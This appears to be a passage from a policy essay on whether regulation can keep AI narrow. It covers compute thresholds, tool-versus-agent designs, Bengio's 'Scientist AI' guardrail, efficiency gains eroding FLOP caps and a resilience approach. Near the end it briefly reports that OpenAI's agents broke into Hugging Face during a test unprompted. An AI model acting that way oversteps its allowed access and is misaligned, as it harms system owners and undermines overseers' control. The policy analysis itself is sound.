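These cases support the premise that rules change products, but they should worry anyone drafting a rule to keep AI narrow. Nvidia and Subaru each changed the feature that regulators measured and kept as much as possible of what customers were paying for. If the law were based on training computation, developers would probably respond with small general models, which can be capable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. If the law were based on declared purpose, suppliers would rewrite their advertisements. A rule about training data and starting weights is harder to satisfy without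 making the model narrower.

Aguirre expects a cap on computation to lead companies to make their smaller systems better, more diverse and more specialised. The first two seem likely. The third is less certain, because in 2026 a small general model can often still serve hundreds of products. The EU has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August, so it is too early to tell whether its rules have led developers to specialise instead.

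### Would people turn the tools into agents?

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that very capable AI could be useful without acting on its own. His essay *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* criticised the institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. Both use the available data to calculate which action would best achieve a goal. An agent then takes that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can choose another.

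Karnofsky's distinction is about autonomy. His tool could know about everything from tax law to virology, so it would not satisfy someone who wants fewer general-purpose models, though it might satisfy someone who mainly fears AI that pursues its own plans.

Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools in the market. A person who must approve every recommendation slows the system down, and in some businesses, such as high-speed share trading, no person could keep up. Gwern also argued that agents learn and think better. A system that can choose which data to study next, which experiment to run or how long to spend on a hard problem will usually do better than one that only receives what its makers supply. Developers who want a better tool therefore have a reason to let it make decisions, at first about its own calculations and later about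 the world.

Events since 2016 have mostly supported Gwern's argument. Language models that at first only answered questions were soon browsing the web and writing and running programs. Anthropic's protein projects ran for 24 to 48 hours at a time, and the operator mainly watched budgets, approved requests for access and restarted sessions that had crashed. Even when people are formally in charge, they may exercise little control. Anthropic found that users approved nearly all of its programming agent's requests.

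Gwern's argument is about commercial pressure, though, and laws often withstand such pressure. Large airliners must still have two pilots, although software does much of the flying. A rule that only a nurse may assign beds could also survive if the hospital's competitors have to follow it.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether general capability has to come from a single agent. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future of many AI services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and others might develop new services as needed. Together, the services could do almost anything a superintelligent agent could, but no single system would have broad goals of its own. Drexler offered this as a reassuring alternative to the usual picture of a single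 self-improving machine.

It is less reassuring for someone who wants to limit generality, because it implies that a rule about components will not limit what they can do together. If 500 narrow services can together run a company, the people who worked there still lose their jobs. People could also put an agent in charge of the services.

Anthropic's experiment is a small example of this. Claude, a general-purpose model, coordinated ten different programs that generated protein structures, plus others that wrote the sequences and predicted which designs would bind. About two thirds of its instructions had nothing to do with biology and instead covered how to pace the spending, delegate work to two layers of sub-agents, and check and report results. None of the specialised programs could have organised the project, and ordinary software could have run only a fixed sequence of steps.

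If that is typical, narrow tools are easy to combine when capable general models are widely available, and much harder to combine without them. Limits on general models would then help keep the tools separate, but limits on the tools alone would not.

Aguirre favours systems assembled from parts, none of which comes close to artificial general intelligence. People could follow how the parts work together, and only the whole would be both very capable and very general. The whole would have to be strictly controllable. For any part that acts on its own, he wants a guarantee, which he defines as a probability of failure plus a reason to believe that figure. Engineers supply such figures for other safety-critical systems. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs will eventually provide them for AI, but he says these proofs currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties. Until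 they work for larger programs, a regulator would have to either withhold approval from an assembled agent under his standard or accept a guess about its probability of failure.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors, proposes another design, called "Scientist AI". It would develop theories that explain the available data and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. It would have no goals and take no actions. It could help human researchers and also serve as a guardrail for other companies' agents, estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate was too high.

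Scientist AI would be extremely general, so it wouldn't help someone who wants narrow systems for their own sake. It also shares a weakness with Karnofsky's tool. A short program could repeatedly ask it which action would best achieve some aim, carry out the answer and describe the result, and the two together would behave much like an agent. The developer could make it refuse such questions or limit who may ask them, but those are restrictions on use and have the same weaknesses as scoped systems.

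So the fourth premise is the hardest to defend as it stands. A weaker version is more plausible, in which the law could leave the components alone and regulate whoever connects them to an agent that acts without approval. Inspectors would then have to examine finished products and how people run them, which is difficult once the components are free to download.

### How long would a fixed threshold last?

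A limit stated in FLOP stays the same while developers learn to do more with each FLOP. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, a model released in January 2025 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model could do it for 0.04 cents.

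This is the price of running a finished model, so it is most relevant to a cap on running computation, like the one Aguirre proposes. Some of the fall comes from better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that chip performance per dollar grows 49% a year, and dividing 13 by 1.49 to remove that effect leaves about 8.7. If prices follow costs, a cap that lets a company run 100,000 copies of a model this year would allow about 870,000 equally capable copies next year. The true figure may well be lower, because competition also pushes prices down. Roodman and Bye also find that the fall slows to 4.7-fold a year once a level of performance is two years old.

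For a limit on training, what matters is how quickly the computation needed to train a model of given ability falls. *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The time before a given ability fits under the limit is:

years = log(computation needed today ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly fall)

A model that would need 10²⁷ FLOP today is a hundredfold over a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in both the EU's presumption of systemic risk and California's SB 27. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, the model would come down to the limit in two years. Other estimates of the yearly fall give quite different answers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several of about three- or fourfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute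 that works on the risks of advanced AI, covers only how fast developers can match existing abilities. Its estimate is 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the method of averaging, and its forecast for the following year is about 20-fold.

| Yearly fall in training computation | Years until the model fits under 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 |

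Legislators could lower the limit every year to keep up. At tenfold a year, it would have to fall to 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 10²³ after two. In less than three years it would drop below the 1.4 × 10²² FLOP used to train the largest Comet, so a limit meant for general models would forbid a narrow medical one. The law would then need an exemption for single-domain training, and inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of chips, since a hundred H100s at full speed could perform 10²² FLOP in about 28 hours.

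All of these rates are uncertain. The Epoch AI article calls the evidence for its own estimate shoddy, and it gives two reasons a cap might slow the erosion. One is that some of the savings in computation come from distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities for about 3% of the computation, but developers had to train the teacher first. If a cap stopped them from training larger models, they would have no new teachers, although they could still use the old ones.

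The other reason is that some improvements work better at larger scale. In one set of experiments, a modern language-model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one when both used 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continues at much larger scales, part of the measured progress came from larger training runs, and developers under a cap would improve more slowly than the table suggests. All the estimates come from years without a cap, so nobody has measured how fast developers would improve under one.

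A cap in one country would not have these effects, because developers elsewhere would still build larger models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best free models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading ones. If a government stopped its own companies from training general models, its citizens could still download models from abroad that were roughly as capable as the previous year's best and run them at home.

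Supporters of limits can reply that a temporary limit is useful. Two years is a long time in AI research, and Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 in the hope of gaining about one year. That is a fair defence of a limit on the most capable models, but such a limit does much less to keep general-purpose AI rare, because the models that become cheap enough to escape it are general-purpose too.

### Resilience instead of restriction

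Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should address catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than through such restrictions. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades.

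Kapoor and Narayanan develop the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts much of their view of jobs and growth, but thinks AI's abilities are so unpredictable, even to developers, that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not happened yet, burdens people other than those causing the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. By that standard, the Sanders-Casar bill is extraordinary in the first two respects, but as a bill in Congress it does not bypass normal lawmaking.

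Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection is that restriction depends on a single barrier. Controls on nuclear weapons have been at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, and even so they have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent for AI, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the leading models within months. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to restrict freely available models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps eventually the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat these restrictions, and the damage would be worse in a society that had prepared no other defenses.

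Aguirre uses the same comparison and reaches the opposite conclusion, because he thinks advanced chips are AI's enriched uranium. The two sides are partly talking about different models. Training the next leading model takes an enormous number of chips, so a government may be able to stop it, but matching last year's leading model takes far fewer, and that number keeps shrinking, according to the figures above. The need for chips is therefore a much stronger barrier to new abilities than to existing ones.

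Resilience means strengthening the targets. For computer security, Kapoor and Narayanan want expert, AI-assisted attack exercises for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who find flaws in their systems. They point out that free automated tools have found software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Defenders benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs ingredients, equipment and practical skill as well as information. These measures work whether the attacker uses a general model, a narrow one or no AI.

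They admit that the United States has not done much of this. It requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the federal government is not good at that. Restricting a few companies is simpler. This makes their policy a weak alternative to restrictions, which the government is more likely to carry out.

Supporters of limits also reply that screening DNA orders and patching software protect against people who misuse AI, but do less about the loss of human control, the replacement of workers or the concentration of power. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that they do not expect AI to escape control, so this part of the dispute is about how capable and independent future systems will be. In July 2026, two months after they wrote, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without anyone asking them to. One incident does not refute the view that AI is a normal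 technology, but better defences would also have to cope with AI agents that attack without being told to.

The two policies are compatible. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run by giving defenders time to prepare, and Aguirre wants a national effort to make software verifiably secure. They disagree about how much to restrict and for how long. If a limit on general models lasts only a year or two, its value depends heavily on whether hospitals and power companies use that time to fix their systems.
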